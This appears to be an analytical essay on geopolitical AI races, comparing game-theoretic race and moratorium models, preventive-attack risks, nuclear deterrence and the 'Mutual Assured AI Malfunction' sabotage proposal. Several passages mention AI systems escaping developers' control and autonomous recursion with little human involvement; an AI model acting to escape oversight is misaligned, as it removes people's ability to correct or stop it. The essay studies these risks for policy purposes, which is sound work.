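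For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. Above about 8.9 times, both pause unconditionally, and in between they need trust to pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less tempted to race when speed is less certain to bring victory.

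A "pause" in this model is unusually attractive because it removes the risk completely, yet one of the two states still wins and superintelligence still arrives. A real pause might leave hard safety problems unsolved, which would make the case for it weaker than the formulas imply.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite evidence including expert statements and opinion polls from 2023 onwards, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This shows that concern has spread, but it is much weaker evidence about how the leaders in Washington and Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against defeat, which is the comparison the model depends on. Roussel and colleagues themselves think the room for a moratorium is limited for now.

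### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a state adds by joining a race that its rival has already begun. In the invented game, joining raised the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, and restraint became the best choice against a racing rival once D passed 195. If joining adds nothing, no catastrophe is large enough to make the state hold back. If it adds ten points, so that the probability is 30% when both race, the threshold falls to 35. A modest change in this one unknown probability would therefore lead to a much more hopeful conclusion than Tan's.

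The RAND model gives the same result as Tan's on this point. The shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so it doesn't affect how a country should respond to an accelerating rival, and a mutual race is always an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful because their analysis starts earlier, when both countries can still choose the slower pace together. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win and so prevent a catastrophe its rival would have risked. Pausing therefore makes the world safer even if the rival races, so a large enough danger can give a state reason to pause alone.

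The models can therefore all be right about the situations they describe, and they show which beliefs would have to be true for a race, or a pause, to make sense. But none is fitted to data, so none shows which situation the United States and China are in. No race to AGI has finished, and nobody has measured how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. The 15% in the moratorium model comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the paper acknowledges that such estimates are very uncertain.

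These models also leave out a great deal. Most treat each country as a single decision-maker, although each has several competing companies. The RAND report notes that a lagging country might gain by learning from the leader, which would make first place less valuable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

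The most important thing the invented game leaves out may be differences in belief. Suppose Washington puts its own loss from a catastrophe at 50, while Beijing puts its own at only 10. Beijing would race whatever Washington did, so Washington would race too, even though it would have held back alongside a cautious rival. Both would also race if Beijing were just as worried as Washington but Washington didn't believe it.

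### Whether it helps to know more about the rival

The RAND report concludes that cooperation needs ways for each country to check what the other is doing. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. These findings seem to conflict, but they concern different kinds of knowledge. A country has less reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is keeping to a slower pace, but more reason if it learns that its rival is only two weeks behind.

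Tan expects both effects, one after the other. While reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from AGI, the leader can ignore the threat and concentrate on safety. As one side gets close, the other can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. An agreement that only makes progress visible could therefore work for years and fail in the last few months, unless the loser could also expect a share of the benefits.

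### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to avoid these dangers by building a large lead over China. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, he writes that developers might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute from making systems more capable to making them safe. He argues that the United States could do that with a two-year lead, but would rush ahead for fear of China if its lead were only two months. He thinks a treaty would be too fragile, because either side could break out of it quickly and gain enormously by doing so.

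The moratorium model gives this argument some support. In one case, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both sides follow the same policy, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The frontrunner's best choice is then to pause, even though the laggard races. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, because the side that paused is still more likely to win. But the frontrunner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, which a government might refuse to accept.

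A lead also has to be big enough to allow a pause. The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind, so a six-month pause could use up the whole American lead. A single American company might have even less time to pause, since its closest competitor may be another American company.

The main reply, in *Against racing to AGI*, is that trying to extend the US lead can shrink it, because China may speed up in response. For example, if the United States is seven months ahead and both countries double their pace, its lead falls to three and a half months. Doubling the pace also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, and competition draws people and compute away from safety work.

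A country can also lose its lead if a rival copies or steals its technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies generally reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would stop a determined operation by a major state. A rival that expected to lose the race might also turn to sabotage or a preventive attack.

Aschenbrenner agrees about theft and wants the laboratories locked down. He also argues that China could compete if it tried, since it can build power plants faster than the United States and make chips that are good enough. That supports his case for urgency but weakens his case for a safety lead, because a sprint gains less of a lead the more easily China can respond. If a chip shortage kept China from responding, the lead could grow, but there would be less need to hurry.

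His supporters argue more convincingly that safety research needs powerful systems to study, so slowing down would delay the solutions along with the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers would still have more time with each generation of systems. They add that many of the necessary responses, such as laws and international agreements, depend on institutions that better AI can't speed up much.

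The argument also assumes that the leader could stop. *Against racing to AGI* draws on a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe only while their ability to control AI keeps ahead of what their AI can do. Tests can warn them that their AI is about to outgrow that control, but a warning is useless to a company or government that can't halt its own project. A country that had spent years removing every obstacle to speed might find it hard to stop when it had planned to use its lead. Better security at the laboratories avoids this problem because it protects the existing lead without making anyone go faster.

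## Whether fear of losing could lead to a preventive attack

A state that expects to lose a race can try to catch up, accept second place or attack the leader's project. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations as preventive attacks, as well as missile strikes. An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them.

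A government launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes that an enemy is about to strike, for instance by bombing missiles while the enemy is fuelling them. A government that bombs a half-built data centre faces no such immediate threat. Its attack is preventive, because it fights now to avoid fighting from a weaker position in a few years. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually isn't. People who write about AI often mix up the two. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman call an attack on American data centres "preemptive", but it would be preventive, since its purpose would be to stop the United States from finishing superintelligence.

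### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two rivals who could foresee its result should both prefer a deal that gives each side about what it would have won by fighting. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they misjudge each other, because each keeps secrets and has an interest in bluffing. Another is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

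Suppose the United States is a year away from superintelligence and offers China a treaty that guarantees its territory, government and trade. Even if the offer is sincere, a later president might want better terms, and if superintelligence had given the United States a decisive advantage, no court or army could hold it to the treaty. China's leaders can foresee this. If they expect the later terms to be bad enough, they may prefer to fight while they still can.

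Better information can prevent a war that comes from misjudgement, but it doesn't solve a commitment problem. If both sides knew exactly how strong the United States would be in a year, China would have more reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help states make binding commitments, but the weaker side has to decide whether to attack before AGI exists, when this would help least.

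The argument that an AI race could lead to a preventive attack needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage.
2. The rival would realise this while it could still act.
3. An attack would stop the project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
4. War now would look better to the rival than subjection later.

Katzke and Futerman argue that supporters of a race already accept much of this argument, because they want the United States to race on the grounds that losing would be intolerable. Beijing would have the same reason to fear losing. Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know about the project, or expected to win. But they think the case for racing assumes that states are well informed, and that a project of the necessary size would be very hard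 to hide. A rival would expect to win only if the race were close, and a close race creates pressure to cut corners on safety.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A state would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that AI is unlikely to make either possible.

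Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. The country has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make the Kim regime give up its nuclear programme. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. So even if AGI made one country enormously rich, that country couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

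Fearon notes that a disarming strike would be unrehearsed. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the software. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, and China could move some into Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. A commander could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result without information it wouldn't have.

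Fearon argues that states can guard against cyberattacks on the systems that control their nuclear weapons by disconnecting these systems more thoroughly and protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

Missile defence has similar problems. A defender would have to stop hypersonic missiles that can change course and are hidden among many decoys. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences. States could also smuggle in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle drugs and as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

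Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or military commanders, though he considers this fanciful. He is more worried about partial improvements. If AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the other side would rush to protect its weapons, and in a crisis each government might fear that the other was about to strike. An early lead in AI could also help a state seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed opponent.

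Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Nobody can refute this argument, because it sets no limit on what a superintelligence could do, but for the same reason nobody can use it to estimate how likely the danger is. Fearon's countermeasures, by contrast, are specific, and several use existing technology.

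Fearon's case is weaker on timing. Building decoys, dispersing weapons and replacing communications could take years, and he thinks AI would be more destabilising if it arrived quickly. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage would be decisive only if it came quickly, because other states could keep up if military power grew gradually. A state would therefore be best protected if it started the countermeasures before it knew it needed them. China has more reason to start early than the United States, since it has far fewer warheads.

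### Whether the rival would believe it in time

A government is unlikely to go to war over superintelligence unless it believes the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, because nobody has experience of it. This disbelief makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also makes leaders less likely to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

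Mueller suggests that Beijing might not want to attack even if it believed the United States would reach AGI first. China could let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and then try to put them to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. Both possibilities fit China's published plans, which focus on applying AI.

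Beliefs could change, however. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) discusses RAND research that found preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may also make war more likely. Companies and officials who talk about permanent American superiority have the same problem, because Chinese leaders hear them too.

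A government would struggle to get good evidence for a preventive attack while there was still time to carry it out. An attack could help the attacker most early in a project, but the evidence that the project will succeed is weak then, so the government might start a war over a system that would never have worked. The evidence would be much stronger if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but the attacker might have only weeks to act and could miss its chance.

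States that can't tell whether a new capability is defensive or offensive tend to assume the worst. Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more transparent AI race as an answer to this uncertainty. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's abilities and limits and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

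Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, as "cognitive infrastructure" that could, for example, simulate the economic effects of sanctions or estimate how a rival would react to a blockade. Many crises get worse because governments misread each other, so forecasts that both sides trusted could reduce such mistakes. Governments and companies could build their own systems and agree on how to test them, which assumptions to use and how to present the results. She doesn't expect the United Nations to run one system for everyone.

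To follow each other's progress, governments would need published test results, some information about the models and evidence of how much compute each project used, but not the model weights. Kreps accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage if it was alone in disclosing this, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also accepts that errors in AI forecasts could make a crisis worse, and wants armed forces to test the systems and agree in advance on how to deal with failures.

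Kreps has a good answer to wars that begin with misjudgement, but a weaker one to the commitment problem. Suppose both governments ran the same simulation and it showed, correctly, that one of them would dominate the other within a year. Neither would have misjudged the other, but the one facing domination would still have a reason to attack. Faster progress would increase this danger if it caused a sudden change in power, but reduce it if it revealed that AGI was less decisive than people feared, or if both countries reached AGI at about the same time.

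### Whether an attack would stop the project

An attack can succeed by temporarily setting back a rival's AI programme. Katzke and Futerman imagine a limited strike that destroys enough data centres or chip factories to remove the American lead. Since the best Chinese models trail by roughly four to eight months, a strike that delayed the United States by half a year might be enough, but it would achieve very little if China were three years behind.

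The data centres that Katzke and Futerman discuss are large, fixed targets, but AI is hard to destroy in other ways. A company can keep copies of its model weights in several places, and its researchers would still know how to build the model. The RAND work that Clark discusses recommends spreading development over several hardened data centres, so that no single site is essential. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Such protection is expensive, and as Mueller points out elsewhere, an attacker can target whichever weak points remain.

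States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, but the United States considered attacking China's and decided against it. In 1963 the Kennedy administration studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including military action. American envoy Averell Harriman raised the Chinese programme with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow, but Khrushchev wasn't interested in joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power and that an attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years. China tested its first bomb that October, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

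Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium for a bomb, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 was more clearly successful, since Syria never rebuilt it.

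Iran's nuclear programme has survived many attacks. Around 2010 Stuxnet, malware that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes did heavy damage, but afterwards international inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in early 2026, which suggests that the earlier strikes hadn't been enough.

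Governments have sometimes used force to stop a technology they feared, but these cases are an imperfect guide to AI. None of the targets had nuclear weapons at the time, so the attackers ran much less risk than China or the United States would by attacking each other. On the other hand, a delay of a few months matters little when a country needs years to build a bomb, but it could decide an AI race. The American decision in 1964 is probably the most relevant case, because the United States accepted a rival's new weapon when it didn't think the weapon would be decisive.

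### When war looks better than waiting

A small example with invented numbers shows how the chance of domination and the cost of war affect the choice. Suppose a state values everything the two rivals are competing for at 1. If it fights now, it gets half of that, less the cost of the war, *c*. If it waits, it keeps its half unless its rival gains dominance, in which case it gets only 0.05. Call the probability of dominance *q*. The payoffs are:

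- **Fighting now:** 0.5 − *c*
- **Waiting:** 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.05 × *q*, which equals 0.5 − 0.45*q*

Fighting is better when *q*, the chance that the rival gains dominance, is more than *c*/0.45, where *c* is the cost of war. At a cost of 0.2, the state attacks if it thinks that chance is more than about 44%. At a cost of 0.45, it never gains by attacking, because war would leave it no better off than certain subjection. The state expects only 0.05 under a dominant rival because the rival cannot commit to leaving it more. If the rival could bind itself to leave the state its half, waiting would always yield 0.5 and the state would never gain by attacking.

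These figures are for an attack that is certain to work. If it might fail, the attacker could fight a war and still end up under its rival's control. The table shows how likely the rival's dominance must be for an attack to be worthwhile.

| Cost of war | Attack certain to work | 50% chance of working | 25% chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 89% | Never pays |
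| 0.45 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Nuclear deterrence works mainly by making war more damaging, but an attacker would not necessarily expect a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited, since both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. Suppose subjection to a dominant rival is a loss of 0.45, nuclear war is a loss of 0.9, and a limited strike by itself is a loss of only 0.02. If the risk of nuclear war is 20%, the expected loss from attacking is 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.2, so an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile once the rival's chance of dominance exceeds 44%. If the risk is 48%, attacking is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to become dominant. The same is true at a risk of only 5% for a government that thinks nuclear war is twenty times as bad as subjection.

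Deterrence also matters after the race. If Fearon is right, even the winner would be deterred by its rival's nuclear weapons, so losing might leave a state with 0.4 instead of 0.05. A war whose losses exceeded 0.1 would then be worse than waiting, even if the rival was certain to win the race. But a state that expected AI to make its nuclear weapons useless would have a reason to confront its rival while those weapons still protected it.

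Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to prevent another from doing something that looks harmless, such as training an AI model. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and say a state might do the same if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

In the most direct study of the question, a RAND working paper titled *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways in which the pressure to attack could lead to war and find the probability low in absolute terms. They also find that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper,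 reaches the same conclusions.

A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to make an attack less costly and more likely to succeed. This could explain the finding about monopolies, which may seem surprising because the state that is behind has more to fear. In the example, that expectation would lower *c* and move the state towards the left of the table. On current evidence, the United States is more likely than China to have such a monopoly, so a policy that considers only a Chinese attack on American laboratories leaves out an American attack, which may be more likely.

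Another factor in the RAND research is whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. France would not bomb an American data centre to prevent an American lead, because France doesn't expect the United States to use that lead to destroy it. The figure of 0.05 therefore reflects political hostility as well as technology, so it could change even if the technology stayed the same.

### How Taiwan's chips add to the danger

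Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims as part of China, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the AI chips that Nvidia designs, and American export controls keep China from buying most of the best ones. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore do more immediate harm to American AI companies than to Chinese ones, although TSMC has begun making some advanced chips in Arizona.

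TSMC's factories in Taiwan could be a tempting target for a Chinese government that feared an American lead. Destroying them could slow a long race, but it would come too late to stop a project that was nearly finished, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and would keep the chips already in their data centres. Without new supplies, China might also find it harder to catch up, unless its own factories could make enough chips.

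The greater danger may be that AI makes a war over Taiwan more likely or harder to contain. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. If Beijing instead expected AI to strengthen Taiwan's defenders, it might feel it had to act soon, which is another form of the commitment problem. Mueller points out that once a war had begun for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.

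If China launched a missile strike on an American data centre in peacetime, it would have to expect a war in response. During a war over Taiwan, it would already be suffering much of that harm. In the example, a strike that adds only 0.05 to the losses from a war is worthwhile at an 11% chance of dominance, if it is certain to work. A government that would never start a war over AI might therefore still attack its rival's AI projects during a war over something else.

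## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project may be able to stop it just by threatening to attack it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy around this idea in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

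The threat applies to "destabilising" AI projects, meaning those that could upset the balance of power. The paper doesn't define these precisely, but its main example is an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research, unlike the AI-assisted research companies do now. Thousands of AI systems might design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors see this as the most likely way for one country to gain a sudden lead, and a likely way to lose control of the technology. Because of the risk of losing control, even an ally that doesn't fear American power might want to stop an American recursion.

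The paper orders the possible responses by severity. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage of a rival's AI development, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The most severe response is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether stronger ones are necessary.

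Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will end up in this situation whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted that MAIM would "become the default regime" as governments recognised the danger. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. Security at most AI laboratories is poor, the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

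They don't expect the default situation to be safe unless states manage it. They want governments to explain which projects they would see as a threat and how they would respond, and to keep discussing this as the technology changes. They want new data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments should also avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that suggest they are preparing a bid for dominance, and should let rivals see enough to distinguish such a bid from a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

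### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls this the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence, because a first strike is suicidal as long as both sides can retaliate this way. Under MAIM, by contrast, the threatened attack would come before the rival had attacked anyone.

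| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To damage or destroy an AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | A large missile launch is hard to miss | Progress inside a laboratory may be hard to see or interpret |
| Whether the target can hit back | The attacker has already struck, and expects devastating retaliation | The target still has its conventional and nuclear forces |

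Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list further differences between MAD and MAIM. A government usually knows who has fired missiles at it, but might not know who damaged its data centre. Nuclear retaliation is very likely to succeed, while nobody has tested a campaign of sabotage against a major AI programme. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, so a state can keep them for decades without using them, whereas an advanced AI system might escape its developers' control. Both nuclear powers understand how MAD works, while few governments have thought about MAIM.

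Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics judge MAIM as retaliation when it is a form of pre-emption (or, strictly, prevention). Sabotage can deter even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

That answers the objection about attribution, but the comparison with Iran supports MAIM less than they suggest, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. As in Tan's model, waiting is also riskier under MAIM than under MAD, because the rival's project may succeed before anyone can sabotage it. MAIM might therefore improve race stability by making a sprint less attractive, but worsen crisis stability.

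### The argument in three claims

In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the argument more exactly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, uses the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it has less hope of competing in AI. The argument makes three claims:

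1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The argument for MAIM could support a prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. It could also support a recommendation that people try to get both countries to develop AI slowly together while each remains able to sabotage the other, on the grounds that this is the safest likely path. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, or think MAIM desirable but unlikely.

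Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and the other two about 60% each, assuming the claims before them are true. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the prediction. This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would be 51% if each claim had a probability of 80%, and only about 12% if each had a probability of 50%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

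He counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American development by at least six months, which is close to the current American lead.

### Whether China could see the danger in time

China could expect to be dominated only if it knew roughly how close the United States was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could know this about the other. He argues that chips, computing work and data centres are easiest to watch but can be poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, new designs or more efficient learning could matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved with much less infrastructure than American developers used.

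Observation is harder because a breakthrough could be in use before foreign analysts understood it, and because at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, because American laboratories are less secure and American society is more open. But a spy who learns how far a laboratory has got may also learn how to copy its work, so the laboratory has good reason to treat observation as theft. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced and avoid sabotage.

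Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also say that poor visibility would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM each side would have prepared an attack and announced that it might use it, so a misreading could have worse results. Their better argument is that MAIM gives both governments a reason to show each other more of what they are doing.

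Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence will emerge from many small advances, at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will still take years to test and manufacture. If so, China may never face sudden domination. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might stay close behind by stealing American models. A commenter on their article accepts that China would have less reason for sabotage if the gap were sure to stay small, but argues that a few months' lead could become a very large difference in ability during a recursion.

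MAIM therefore depends on progress being neither too fast nor too slow. China might not notice until too late if superintelligence arrived within days, and the United States might never gain a decisive advantage if it took decades. Delaney thinks it will probably take months to years, which would give China time to act. He also notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might follow American progress closely and still fail to recognise its importance.

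### How false alarms affect red lines

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. These numbers assume that the agencies are quite good at their work.

In 1,000 such years there would be 20 real bids, and the agencies would detect 18 of them. In the other 980 years they would raise 49 false alarms. Of the 67 alarms, 18 would be real, or about 27%. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four, because years without a bid are far more common than years with one.

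The table shows how the result changes with better intelligence, a higher standard of evidence or a more dangerous period.

| Situation | Share of alarms that are real | Share of real bids missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 27% | 10% |
| False alarms in only 1% of quiet years | 65% | 10% |
| Same, but with 60% of real bids detected | 55% | 40% |
| Two independent sources must agree | 87% | 19% |
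| Original agencies, but a 20% chance of a bid each year | 82% | 10% |

A second source helps a great deal if it is independent, but much less if the same event misleads both sources. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when in fact it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Satellite images and purchase records might both confirm the stockpile without showing its purpose.

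The risk also adds up over time. If neither country made a bid for ten years, and each watched the other with the agencies in the original example, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%, assuming each year is independent.

The right response to an alarm depends on how much a government would lose by responding if the alarm were false. In the earlier example of preventive war, where attacking meant a loss of 0.2, a government gained by attacking only if its rival had more than a 44% chance of becoming dominant. A single alarm that was 27% likely to be real would not justify such an attack. But if the loss were only 0.05, the threshold would be 11%, and the same alarm could be enough. A government might therefore be quick to use sabotage that it believed was deniable and would do it little harm, which would be dangerous if that belief were wrong.

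A red line is a threshold that a state warns its rival not to cross. If crossing it led straight to an attack, false alarms would cause many attacks. It would be safer if the first response were reversible, such as a demand for an explanation, and each further escalation required separate evidence. But each step takes time, and a government that expected a recursion to finish within weeks might skip some of them.

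### Whether China would carry out the threat

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that MAIM has workable red lines. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he draws on general deterrence theory to list seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Its ability and will to carry out the threat must both be credible. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must actually be weighing costs and benefits.

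Fully automated AI research would make a poor red line. By the time it begins, there may be little time left to respond. Companies could also hand over a little more of their research to AI each month, so that no single change seemed to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Drawing the line at an earlier level of ability would also be difficult, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and can often improve it after training. A model built to write better software may also be better at AI research.

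Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state may need the inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line that would justify the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI projects, though that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

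Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft near its territory, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A small act of sabotage could also show the United States that it had gone too far, before anyone used missiles.

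These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but they are less helpful when the provocation itself is hard to see. Everybody would notice if the American power grid failed, and radar can track an aircraft, but a training run that is about to lead to superintelligence may look much like one that isn't. Early sabotage also doesn't send a clear message if the victim mistakes it for an accident or ordinary crime. The saboteur might have to admit responsibility to make the message clear, and would then lose the protection of secrecy.

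Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres, which foreign governments could monitor more easily. But such a line would stop harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, and he accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI. It would also change MAIM's purpose from supervising the race to preventing it.

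Beijing would also have to consider how the United States might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that each side would watch the other with almost paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restated their critique in 2026 and added that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

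Hendrycks and Khoja see these as complaints about the race itself. They think a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Governments might come to agree, just as they came to accept MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even if they are morally right, that wouldn't prevent a war if Washington saw a strike on an American data centre as an unprovoked attack. Norms would have to change in both capitals before the first serious sabotage, even though data centres now also run much of the ordinary economy.

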